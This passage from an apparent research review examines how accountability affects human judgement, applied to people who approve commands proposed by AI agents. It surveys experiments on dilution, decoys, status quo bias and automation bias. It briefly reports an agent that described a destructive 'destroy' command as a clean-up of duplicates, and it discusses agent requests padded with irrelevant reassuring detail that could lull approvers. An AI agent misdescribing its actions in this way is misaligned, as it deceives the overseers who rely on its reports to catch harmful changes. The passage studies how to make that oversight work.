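The stakes were also small, since the worst that could happen to an accountable student was an awkward conversation. On 7-point scales, these students reported more nervousness than the others (4.30 against 3.11) but also more fun (3.93 against 3.15), whereas few approvers would enjoy having to explain a lost database.

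### The conditions for better thinking

By the end of the 1990s there were enough experiments to ask what the successful ones had in common. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed them to find out when accountability reduces a bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes the bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also

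- care about accuracy,
- be more interested in how people reach a judgement than in which judgement they reach,
- be reasonably well informed, and
- have a legitimate reason for asking.

Tetlock gave Beck a shorter version in 2017. One of its requirements is that people feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

The manager with the Friday deadline meets hardly any of these conditions. A randomly chosen reviewer who understands databases could meet most of them. But no reviewer can meet the timing condition if the approver accepted the agent's whole plan the day before. Lerner and Tetlock assembled their list from many separate experiments, so an employer can't tell from it how much is lost when one condition is missing.

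The later review by Aleksovska et al., *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, is broader. They searched for publications that mention both "accountability" and "experiment", screened 6,559 records and kept 211. They report many desirable effects of accountability on how individuals decide and behave, so the early findings are unlikely to be peculiar to Tetlock's laboratory. They also warn that such results don't always transfer directly to public administration.

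There are good reasons for that warning. Aleksovska et al. found that 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, and that accountability consistently had larger effects on students than on professionals. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide, which doesn't necessarily mean they check better. The review also relied mainly on published work, and studies that find no effect are usually harder to publish, so the literature may make accountability look more effective than it is.

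Professionals may also respond differently. Advertising account managers, for example, know their clients' tastes far better than a student knows a stranger's. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about the text of an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what would be acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

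### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers have seldom repeated these experiments exactly. Sluga found almost no independent replications among the studies that compare process with outcome accountability, and noted that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce a well-known result from those studies about how people treat failing investments. The best available checks on Tetlock's experiments are two studies that used his methods with a different task.

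Schillemans replaced the murder trial with a bankruptcy in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a failed semi-public organisation. Half suggested that he had mismanaged it, and half suggested that he had not. Participants had limited time and could not take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating with everything they could remember.

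Schillemans first ran this experiment with 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, and accountability had no effect on either group. Conversations afterwards suggested this was because some participants had missed or ignored the notice that someone would assess their judgement, which was one item among the instructions. He then recruited 85 judges and other legal professionals and told some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to the peers and professors in the room. These participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it than colleagues who expected no discussion, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in their written reasons.

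He did not clearly reproduce Tetlock's main finding, that accountability removes bias caused by the order of evidence. Participants in the first two samples gave too much weight to what they had read last, and the professionals were, if anything, slightly more prone to this than the students. In the abstract, he credits accountability with removing the bias, but he reports testing the effect of order only in those two samples, where accountability made no difference to anything. The study does support the claim that accountable professionals read more carefully.

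A policy statement that the firm may review approvals is much like the notice that participants overlooked in the failed first version. An approver who expects to discuss their approvals with a colleague in person next week is in a different situation, even if the written rule is the same.

The other study tested whether accountability makes predictions more accurate. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, gave students the personality test scores of 100 men from a veterans' medical centre in Boston. The students predicted how antisocial each man was and gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. Half of them had signed a consent form for a taped discussion in which they would justify their strategy in front of their peers, a procedure modelled on Tetlock's.

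Accountability did not make the students' predictions more accurate, or change how consistently they judged or how much weight they gave each test score. It did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, as Tetlock and Kim had found, but only among students who saw nothing but strongly predictive scores. Students were severely overconfident throughout. The typical student's ranges contained the true score 38% of the time instead of 75%, and the best student's did so 62% of the time.

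Ruscio's final analysis included 106 students, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy. His results may also conflict with Tetlock and Kim's because the tasks differed. Tetlock and Kim's students had to work out for themselves what a person's answers revealed, whereas Ruscio told his students which scores predicted antisocial behaviour well and which did not. Adding up the scores with equal weights predicted almost as well as the best possible formula, so deeper thought could add little. In two experiments on a related task, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) likewise found that having to justify judgements changed neither accuracy nor the strategies people used.

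The information Ruscio gave the students in his experiment did affect their accuracy. Those who saw only strong predictors made predictions that correlated 0.42 with the true scores on average. For students who also saw weak predictors, the figure was 0.34, even though he had told them which ones were weak. Similarly, an approver might be helped by a screen that puts the target address at the top and leaves out most of the agent's commentary. Making her accountable may not stop the commentary from distracting her, and Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people can give useless details even more weight than others do.

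## Laboratory evidence that accountability can make judgement worse

In most of the experiments where accountability helped, people had been clinging to first impressions or overlooking inconsistent evidence, and thinking harder corrected that. Tetlock and his co-author Richard Boettger suspected that thinking harder would make judgement worse when most of the available information was worthless.

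### More thought about useless details

In a 1989 study, Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Others also read that his friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he called himself cheerful, and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had judged each of these extra details worthless for predicting grades.

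Half the students expected to be interviewed on tape about the information people use to form impressions, and the others answered anonymously. All had five minutes to write down their thoughts before predicting. The experimenters told them to answer 3.0, the average, if they felt they had no useful information.

People tend to make less extreme predictions when irrelevant details surround a useful fact, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In one experiment, students predicted a person's grades from the number of hours that person studied each week. Adding irrelevant details cut the average distance between the predictions and a grade of 3.0 from 0.575 to 0.315 when students were not held accountable, and from 0.62 to 0.11 when they were. Accountable students who saw the details therefore predicted almost average grades both for someone who studied 31 hours a week and for someone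 who studied 3.

In a second task, students rated how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children, using an 11-point scale with 6 as the average. The useful facts were either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The useless facts included his IQ of 110 and a skiing injury.

| What students read | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
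|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant details added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contrary evidence added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting evidence added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

*Average distance of predictions from the midpoint (3.0 for grades, 6 for abuse).*

Accountability made students use more of what they read, whether or not it was useful. They were not simply making cautious predictions near the middle of the scale. Accountable students who had only the useful facts were no more cautious than the others, and those who also read that the hard-working Robert found his courses fascinating made more extreme predictions than students who were not accountable.

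Accountability shrank the difference between students' reactions to contrary evidence and to irrelevant details, from 0.14 to 0.035 for predictions of grades and from 1.30 to 0.20 for predictions of abuse. Tetlock and Boettger had considered the possibility that accountability would make people pickier about evidence, in which case accountable students would have reacted much more to the contrary evidence. Some of the shrinkage was unavoidable, since an average prediction's distance from the midpoint can't fall below zero. Even so, accountable students who had read about Robert's tennis ended up nearly as unsure of him as those who had read that he found his courses boring.

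Their written thoughts suggest why. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial, which would both hurt his grades. A third inferred from the tennis that he had plenty of energy. Accountable students who read such details scored 2.10 for integrative complexity, and the others scored 1.50. More complex thinking explained part of accountability's effect on their predictions, though not clearly all of it. The self-criticism that corrected overconfidence in Tetlock and Kim's students seems to have made these students underconfident.

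Tetlock and Boettger were unsure whether to call this an error. People normally assume that what someone tells them in conversation is relevant, so an experimenter who mentions tennis implies that tennis matters. Accountable students had a further reason to think so, because they were about to discuss how they had used the information. But the experimenters had told everyone that the information might be useless. Dilution is plainly a mistake in tasks with a known right answer, such as guessing which urn a ball came from, but Robert was fictional, so nobody could check which predictions about him were right.

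An approver might face something similar if the agent's request to compare two database layouts came with three paragraphs of explanation. In one sentence, the agent says that the tool will take the database's address from the project's settings, which ought to worry her a little because those settings often point to the live site. In the rest, it says that all the tests passed, that it considered two other tools, and that the file names follow the team's conventions. These details don't help her identify which database the tool will empty, but an approver who is preparing to explain herself may treat them all as evidence that the agent is careful.

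Dilution pulls judgements towards the average, and if most of an agent's proposals are sound, the average proposal is safe. Irrelevant detail should therefore make a worrying fact seem less worrying and lead the reviewer to approve. Diluting a reassuring fact does much less harm, since she would approve an average proposal anyway.

In the earlier worked example, a proposal that the check flagged had a 45.7% chance of being bad, against an average of 5%. Suppose that padding shrinks the gap between those figures by the same fraction as it shrank the grade predictions, although nobody has shown that the fraction is the same for database commands. An unaccountable approver would then put the risk at about 27%, and an accountable one at about 12%. If the blame they expected was 10 for a bad approval and 1 for a needless refusal, both would still refuse, because the cutoff would be 9.1%. But the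 accountable approver would approve if the blame for a needless refusal rose to about 1.4. Without the padding, it would have to rise to 8.4.

The danger is probably greatest when she has a hint but no proof. If she has confirmed that the address belongs to the live database, extra text about file names should not change her mind, although the experiment did not test conclusive evidence. Tetlock and Boettger also expected dilution to disappear if the details were too remote to work into a story, such as methane storms on Jupiter. An agent's padding usually concerns the same project, so it is seldom that remote.

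Besides cutting the agent's commentary, an employer could add useful facts to the screen, as the bottom row of the table suggests. If the screen showed that the address matches the live site and that the last backup is four days old, an accountable approver would probably give those facts more weight than an unaccountable one would.

### Drugs that would save more lives than they cost

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994), participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. This is closer to an approver's decision than predicting Robert's grades, which doesn't commit anyone to anything. The experiment varied the drug's risks, its benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions.

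People were more willing to accept a drug with lower risks or greater benefits. They were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on the market and if they felt accountable. When a drug not yet on the market carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

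Tetlock and Boettger think two motives reinforce each other here. People generally weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they want to avoid blame, which is most likely when a change they allowed harms an identifiable group. If a drug's side effects kill patients, their families can complain about the decision to allow it, but patients who die because the drug was unavailable may never have heard of it.

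Accountable participants who faced risky unsold drugs also thought about them in more integratively complex ways. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, that had looked like a sign of better judgement, but here it went together with delay and buck-passing. A manager might be impressed by an approver's balanced notes on the risks and not notice that the request had been waiting for two days. Catch rates and false refusal rates count only answered requests, so a firm would have to track unanswered and reassigned ones separately.

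Whether the accountable participants judged worse depends on one's ethics. Tetlock and Boettger point out that a choice can look irrational in one ethical or political framework and reasonable in another. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a principled reason to keep a risky drug off the market. But that principle applies equally when nobody will ask about the decision, so it does not explain why accountability would change the answer. Perhaps accountability made people take a principle they already held more seriously, but the simpler explanation is that they were protecting themselves.

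A real regulator may have the same tendency. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries far too much about approving harmful drugs compared with rejecting useful ones, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this worse. In their simple model of the trade-off, a patient should take a drug if i > w × r, where i is the chance that it saves him, r is the chance that it kills him, and w is the weight he gives to a death caused by the drug. With w = 1.5, a drug with a 10% chance of killing him must have more than a 15% chance of saving him. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer w = 1, which gives him the best chance of staying alive.

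They mention oxaliplatin, a cancer drug that the FDA approved in 2002, after at least 29 other countries. Such cases can't show that accountability caused the caution, because there is no unaccountable FDA to compare with. The agency also became much faster after a 1992 law set target times for its reviews and let it charge companies fees. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and by 2012 the United States no longer had a clear overall lag. A target time makes a regulator accountable for delay too. An employer could also set one for approvers, though that might rush them.

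The FDA is also less cautious about drugs already on sale. Once it has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may prescribe it for others that the agency never assessed, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the agency mostly ignores this. They cite a study of prescribing in 2001 that found little or no scientific support for 73% of such uses. An approver could be similarly strict the first time an AI agent asks to use a tool, then grant standing permission and never check what the agent does with it.

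Caution that leads to more deaths in the drug experiment might still be right for actions that affect a database, because losing a database can do far more harm than a needless refusal. A firm might welcome a push towards refusal if its approvers say yes to everything, but the same push would make things worse if they already refuse too much.

Accountable approvers may also avoid commands just because they are unfamiliar. Tetlock and Mellers list indiscriminate aversion to ambiguity among the documented effects of accountability. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that when people can learn from experience and change course, they should prefer the option they know less about if two options have the same expected risk, because they can continue if it turns out well and stop if it doesn't. For an approver, this only makes sense if a bad result is reversible. Trying a new tool on a copy of the database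 meets that condition, but an accountable approver may still refuse it.

### Choosing the option with a ready-made reason

Refusing isn't always the easiest answer to defend. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it, especially when they expect others to judge them. He had 372 marketing students choose between products. He promised some of them confidentiality. He told others that a booklet would list their choices under their names, and that the class would evaluate them and might ask for reasons.

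In one task, students chose between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. Some also saw a decoy, a third six-pack that was clearly worse than one of these two but not the other. For example, a $3.10 six-pack rated 75 costs more than the $2.80 one but is no better. Nobody has a reason to buy the decoy, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two.

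Among students who did not have to justify their choice, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% chose it when the decoy favoured the cheap beer. Among students who might have to give reasons, 87% and 53% did. When the decoy favoured the cheap beer, accountability barely raised that beer's share, from 42% to 44%. Simonson thinks students expected their classmates to view the better beer more favourably.

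His explanation is that students didn't know how much their classmates cared about price or quality. An argument based on either might fail, but "this one is better than that one" is true whatever the audience cares about. Not knowing the audience's views, which Tetlock considers a condition for self-critical thinking, can therefore also lead people to look for a reason that nobody could dispute, even if it has little to do with their choice.

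An agent could create the same situation by offering an approver three options: change the live database now after a quick backup, change it now without a backup, or wait until a colleague has tried the change on a copy. The option without a backup makes the one with a backup look prudent, and many reviewers would accept "I chose the one with a backup" as a justification. The approver might therefore pick a change that she would have questioned if the agent had proposed it alone, even if nobody included the worse option to influence her.

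Simonson also found that people prefer a middle option. They chose a product more often when it was in the middle of the range than when it was at the end, by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Having to justify the choice strengthened this preference in a pilot study with 147 students, but not reliably in the main study. It did have an effect at Simonson's own university, where the threat of a class discussion seems to have been more believable. The evidence that accountability leads people to compromise is therefore weaker than the evidence about decoys.

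He then asked another 100 students how a class would react to each choice. They expected less criticism of middle options but did not think them easier to justify. One complaint was that people who choose them are "wishy washy". An approver who lets the agent run half of its commands might similarly escape criticism without having a good argument for the choice, even though making half of a database change can be worse than making all of it or none.

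A later paper, *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, suggests a partial remedy. Looking for reasons that will satisfy other people maintains or increases the influence of decoys, while thinking about how much one might regret the choice reduces or removes it. A firm could ask the approver which answer she would regret more before asking her for a written reason. That might make her check the backup more carefully, or it might just frighten her into refusing.

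### Pleasing one's own department

When an approver knows what her audience wants, she may give that answer. *Do the Right Thing*, Brown's experiment with advertising staff, found that people can also please an audience by relying on the kind of evidence it respects. Staff first gave their own opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one.

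Accountability made account managers and researchers give the data more weight and creative staff give it less. Supervisors in account management and research tend to favour numbers, while creative departments value empathy and personal judgement, so each group moved towards the style of reasoning its own department favoured. Brown calls this "policy bolstering".

This would be hard to spot in an approval log. A developer whose colleagues trust automated tests might approve the database command because the tests passed, while a security engineer whose colleagues admire suspicion might refuse it because something about it bothers her. Both could honestly tell a reviewer that they had followed the evidence. If the firm requires both signatures and makes each person answer to their own department, the two may find it harder to agree, as Brown warns about diverse groups generally.

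Accountability also made the advertising staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. It had made the students who judged Robert and David slightly less confident. This may be because the staff knew which kinds of argument would be well received at work, while the students did not know what their interviewer would ask. If so, approvers who have worked somewhere for years are more likely to become overconfident than the early experiments suggest, and their confidence would not show a firm that they had checked.

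The professionals did better than the students in one respect. When the research data were of little use, accountable staff relied more on their own judgement, so they had noticed that the data were weak. Dilution may therefore be less of a problem for people who know the material. For example, an experienced database engineer might know to skip the paragraph about file names, while a new recruit might not.

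### Is approval or refusal the default?

Participants in the drug experiment could easily tell which answer would preserve the status quo. For an unsold drug, it was to keep it off the market, and for a drug already on sale, it was to leave it there. They tolerated more risk from drugs already on sale. We can't predict how accountability will affect an approver without knowing which answer she sees as the status quo, and an agent's request can be read either way. Rejecting the request leaves the database unchanged, but approval may seem like the default because the agent recommends it, her employer wants most of the work to go through, and she may already have approved 39 requests that morning.

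Suppose first that the website is working normally when the agent asks to run its comparison. If she refuses, the site keeps working. If she approves and the data vanish, customers will lose their accounts because of a change she allowed. The drug experiment suggests that accountability would make her refuse, wait or send the request to a colleague. This would raise both her catch rate and her false refusal rate. She would also have a good excuse for refusing too much. Tetlock and Mellers describe intelligence analysts who defend a false alarm as the right mistake, since missing a real threat would have been far worse.

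Now suppose the command and the wrong address are the same, but the agent is halfway through moving the site to a new server, the site is offline, and the same comparison is the last step before it comes back. Refusing would now interrupt a plan already under way, and the identifiable victims are the customers who can't log in. The same motives would push her towards approval, so both rates would fall.

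Other details of the job may matter as much.

| Situation | Answer that leaves things alone | Likely error under accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first request to touch a live system | Refuse | Refusing sound changes |
| Unanswered requests lapse after an hour | Refuse | Holding up sound changes |
| Unanswered requests go ahead after an hour | Approve | Letting bad changes through unread |
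| The last step of a half-finished move | Approve | Approving a bad step to get it finished |

These predictions extend the drug experiment to situations it did not test. The two rows about unanswered requests are the easiest for an employer to act on. Accountable participants were especially likely to postpone decisions about risky new drugs. If approvers do the same, a firm that lets unanswered requests lapse will lose time, while a firm that lets them go ahead automatically will get the changes that worried its approvers most.

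An agent's description of its action can also affect which answer looks like the default. Grigorev's agent described its "destroy" command as a clean-up of duplicates, which sounded like restoring the previous state. Even an approver wary of change would find approving such a command easy to defend.

The decision an approver treats as the default may also shift during the day. The first request to change the live database looks like an exception, and she could easily explain refusing it. After she has approved 39 requests, a refusal is harder to explain. Accountability could therefore make her refuse too many sound changes at nine o'clock and approve too many bad ones by noon.

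## Experiments with automated aids and AI advice

In the experiments described so far, people judged students, drugs and beer without advice from a machine. An approver starts with the agent's recommendation and may see no reason to look further after reading it. In the 1990s, researchers began testing whether accountability makes people check an automated aid's advice. Most of the early tests used flight simulations in which the aid was usually right and the instruments showed when it was wrong.

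### An aid that is usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simplified plane on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

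The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed only 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this advice 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

These students did not always follow the aid. They followed about 65% of its wrong directives and responded correctly to about 94% of the events it handled correctly. Overall, they gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students without an aid. But that total counts every event equally, however serious the mistake.

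On average, they also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. An approver who says AI agents often make mistakes may likewise approve the next command without reading it, because doubting the agents in general doesn't help her identify which commands are wrong.

Students who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlation was 0.44 for missing events and 0.66 for following bad advice. This suggests that giving people back that responsibility might reduce such errors. But the students answered after the task, so some may have been explaining to themselves why they had stopped watching.

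In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce errors. Some students had a co-pilot who was also responsible for monitoring the instruments, some saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, and some learned in training that they must verify every directive, not merely that they could. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Only a training session that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them helped. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

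A firm might therefore gain little from requiring approvers to verify every database's address, or from requiring a second signature. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, much as a second approver usually has her own job to do. But the students who had to verify under Skitka's rule didn't expect to tell anyone how they had done it, which is an important difference from accountability.

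### Answering for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added that expectation in an experiment published in 2000. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, participants in simulated flights had to justify their strategies and results. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for something narrower, such as their tracking or response times, did not show the same improvement.

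Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues report in *Check the box!* that people who learned beforehand that they were responsible for the quality of their decisions also verified the aid's recommendations more often. Cummings adds that their overall performance improved. So they seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to ignore the aid.

This experiment provides the most direct support for accountability as a remedy for automation bias. It also suggests that a firm could gain nothing from accountability if it holds people accountable for speed. The fastest way to respond to an aid is to do what it recommends, so someone who has to justify her speed has even less reason to look at the gauges. A manager who asks an approver every week why her queue is so long is holding her accountable for speed rather than scrutiny.

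### Pilots who felt accountable

Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar experiment with professional pilots in *Automation bias*. Pilots of planes with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed or misled them, but making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

In another comparison, pilots who had reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. This does not by itself show that employers should make approvers feel accountable and worry little about the formal rules, even though Hall and colleagues define accountability as a state of mind.

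The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the researchers assigned the pilots' instructions but not their feelings of accountability. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not change how they check. Catching several faults could also lead a pilot to describe herself as someone who takes responsibility. And Mosier and colleagues made this comparison after the planned one had failed, when dividing a group in enough different ways will eventually turn up a division that seems to matter.

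Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also linked less automation bias to people's perception that they were accountable, so the word "effects" in the title may be too strong.

The result also doesn't show that accountability is useless to professionals. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and a regulator, and their own lives depend on the plane, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may have added little. If so, accountability could do more for an office worker who has approved commands for months without being questioned. But this is a guess, and the students in the 2000 experiment might just have been easier to influence, as students generally are in these studies.

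The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there when they described how they had made their decisions. This is a problem for any system that relies on people to explain their decisions. An approver could sincerely tell a reviewer that she had seen the address of the scratch database on her screen when she had only expected to see it, so the reviewer would need a record of what the screen showed.

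### When the aid is often wrong

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them identify targets. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

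Shah and Bliss favour the obvious interpretation, that accountability protected students from the bad aid. The experiment was small, with about 13 students in each of the four combinations if they were evenly divided. Neither aid was much like an agent whose proposals are sound 95% of the time. Someone whose aid is wrong in two cases out of five soon learns that checking is worthwhile. An approver who reviews forty commands, each with a 5% chance of being bad, has about a one in eight chance of seeing no bad ones. She may be just as accountable as the students were, but she gets much less practice at catching mistakes.

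Having to justify a judgement may not help people who have a good decision aid. In a 1990 experiment by the accounting researcher Robert Ashton, auditors predicted companies' bond ratings. Having to justify their predictions improved the predictions of auditors who worked without an aid, but not of those who had one. Perhaps people who expect to defend a judgement want it to look like their own. An approver with the same motive might reject an AI agent's sound proposals to show that she doesn't approve everything automatically.

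Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two studies of accountability among people working with automation: the flight experiment from 2000 and the one by Shah and Bliss. He ran his own experiment with 40 people who managed resources alongside an AI agent in a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half were told that nobody was collecting data.

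Those who expected an interview shared more resources with the agent. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that they also took more time. The comparison probably overstates the effect of accountability, because people who think nobody is collecting data have little reason to try. Sharing resources with an agent also differs from checking its work. Cooperation is easy to defend in a game about working together, and an approver who responded to accountability by cooperating more with her agent would approve more of its commands, including the bad ones.

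### Choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment closer to office work and to what European law requires of it. They had 93 people, mostly psychology students, act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants picked the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI system's ratings. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could spot the errors only if they opened the applicants' individual pages.

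One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Instructions | "I checked because I felt responsible" (1 to 5) | Detail pages opened, first job | Detail pages opened, second job | Correct picks out of 5, first job | Correct picks out of 5, second job |
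|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.64 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warned about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 3.50 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

*Averages from Kupfer and colleagues. The first column paraphrases a questionnaire item.*

People in the third group were more likely to say that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but their recorded clicks did not differ reliably from those of the group with basic instructions. As with the pilots, people's reports of their checking were a poor guide to what they had done. If an employer introduced accountability and then surveyed approvers, they might all report being more careful even if the logs showed little change.

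The warning did prompt some extra checking. For the first job, people who had read it opened almost seven more detail pages than those with basic instructions. For the second, they spent more time on the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Along with Skitka's training session, this suggests that approvers may benefit more from hearing how a machine fails than from hearing that it is their duty to check it. The warned participants also wrongly believed that they had chosen better.

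None of the instructions improved people's choices. There was little room for improvement, because people with basic instructions already picked more than four of the five right applicants on average. People who opened more of the individual pages chose better, but this may be because careful people do both, as may also have been true of the pilots.

The experiment is weaker evidence against accountability than it looks. For the first job, the true effect of responsibility on the number of detail pages opened could plausibly have been between about four fewer and about eight more, a range that includes an effect as large as the warning's. The accountability was also weak, because participants expected some questions but didn't know who would read the answers or what would happen if the answers were bad. Schillemans's legal professionals, who remembered the evidence better when they were accountable,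 expected to explain themselves face to face.

Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation, taken from the 2000 flight experiment. People in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so even a group with basic instructions may feel somewhat responsible. If so, such experiments underestimate the effect of accountability on someone who has never expected to be questioned. Tetlock and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by promising the comparison group anonymity.

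### Paying people to resist wrong advice

Several recent experiments have studied how people use AI advice when they earn money for being right. These experiments test rewards, which Vieider found to have different effects from accountability, but they show how people use AI when they have a reason to care about the answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Of the three stronger models they tried, some often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question.

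In the third experiment, some participants could ask the AI for advice and others could not. Some people in each group gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of these stakes before every question.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
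| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Putting money at stake made people ask the AI less often, about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, and those with access to the AI got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI to ask. With AI advice and money at stake, participants lost roughly 6 cents per question on average, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every time.

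An approver is more like the participants in the fourth experiment, who saw the advice whether or not they wanted it. They answered "I don't know" 1% of the time when no money was at stake and 7% of the time when it was. For an approver, the equivalent of that answer is to refuse a command she doesn't understand, or to pass it to someone who does. But the agent's explanation may make her think she understands it. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 among people who had no AI and 76 among those who could consult one.

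Accountability might improve scrutiny more than a ten-cent incentive. People who expect a reviewer to ask how they knew something may notice that they are relying only on the AI's word, though they may consider that a good enough reason. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this, and the film questions would make it hard to test because participants had no file they could open to check the answers.

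Marcoccia and colleagues had their AI give wrong advice because relying on AI can be sensible when it is right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied a more useful AI in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They rewarded people online for correctly judging whether statements were true, and showed them estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, of how likely each statement was to be true.

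Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, as critics of automation fear, but this only slightly affected the quality of the information they gathered themselves. Their mistake was to give the AI too little weight because they overrated their own information. If an AI is well calibrated, 95% of the statements it rates as 95% likely to be true are true, so someone who always agrees with it on those statements will be right 95% of the time. Participants were right less often than that when the AI was this confident.

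Agarwal and colleagues therefore found that the best system let the AI decide on the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, even the best division of labour would be hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

For a firm with a reliable agent, this is a serious argument against making approvers generally more suspicious, but it is weaker when the AI proposes actions, for two reasons. Agarwal and colleagues counted both kinds of error equally, whereas an emptied database does far more damage than a delayed comparison. Their participants also saw a calibrated probability. The agent that proposed comparing two database layouts gave only a one-line reason, so its approver could not have told a routine request from one that needed ten minutes of review.

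### Explanations and the feeling of responsibility

Making an agent explain more may help when its reason is too short to judge, but Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that explanations can backfire by making people feel that the AI is responsible for the result.

Researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. A model advised them. It was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers had tampered with its inputs so that half its advice was wrong. About half the participants also saw which features of a car had influenced the model's estimate. Over the twelve cars, participants abandoned a correct first answer after wrong advice about once on average and corrected a wrong first answer after good advice 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

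People who found the AI's reasoning clear were more likely to say it was responsible for the outcome, and those people were more likely to give up a correct answer. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people notice bad advice but also increase trust in the AI and shift responsibility to it.

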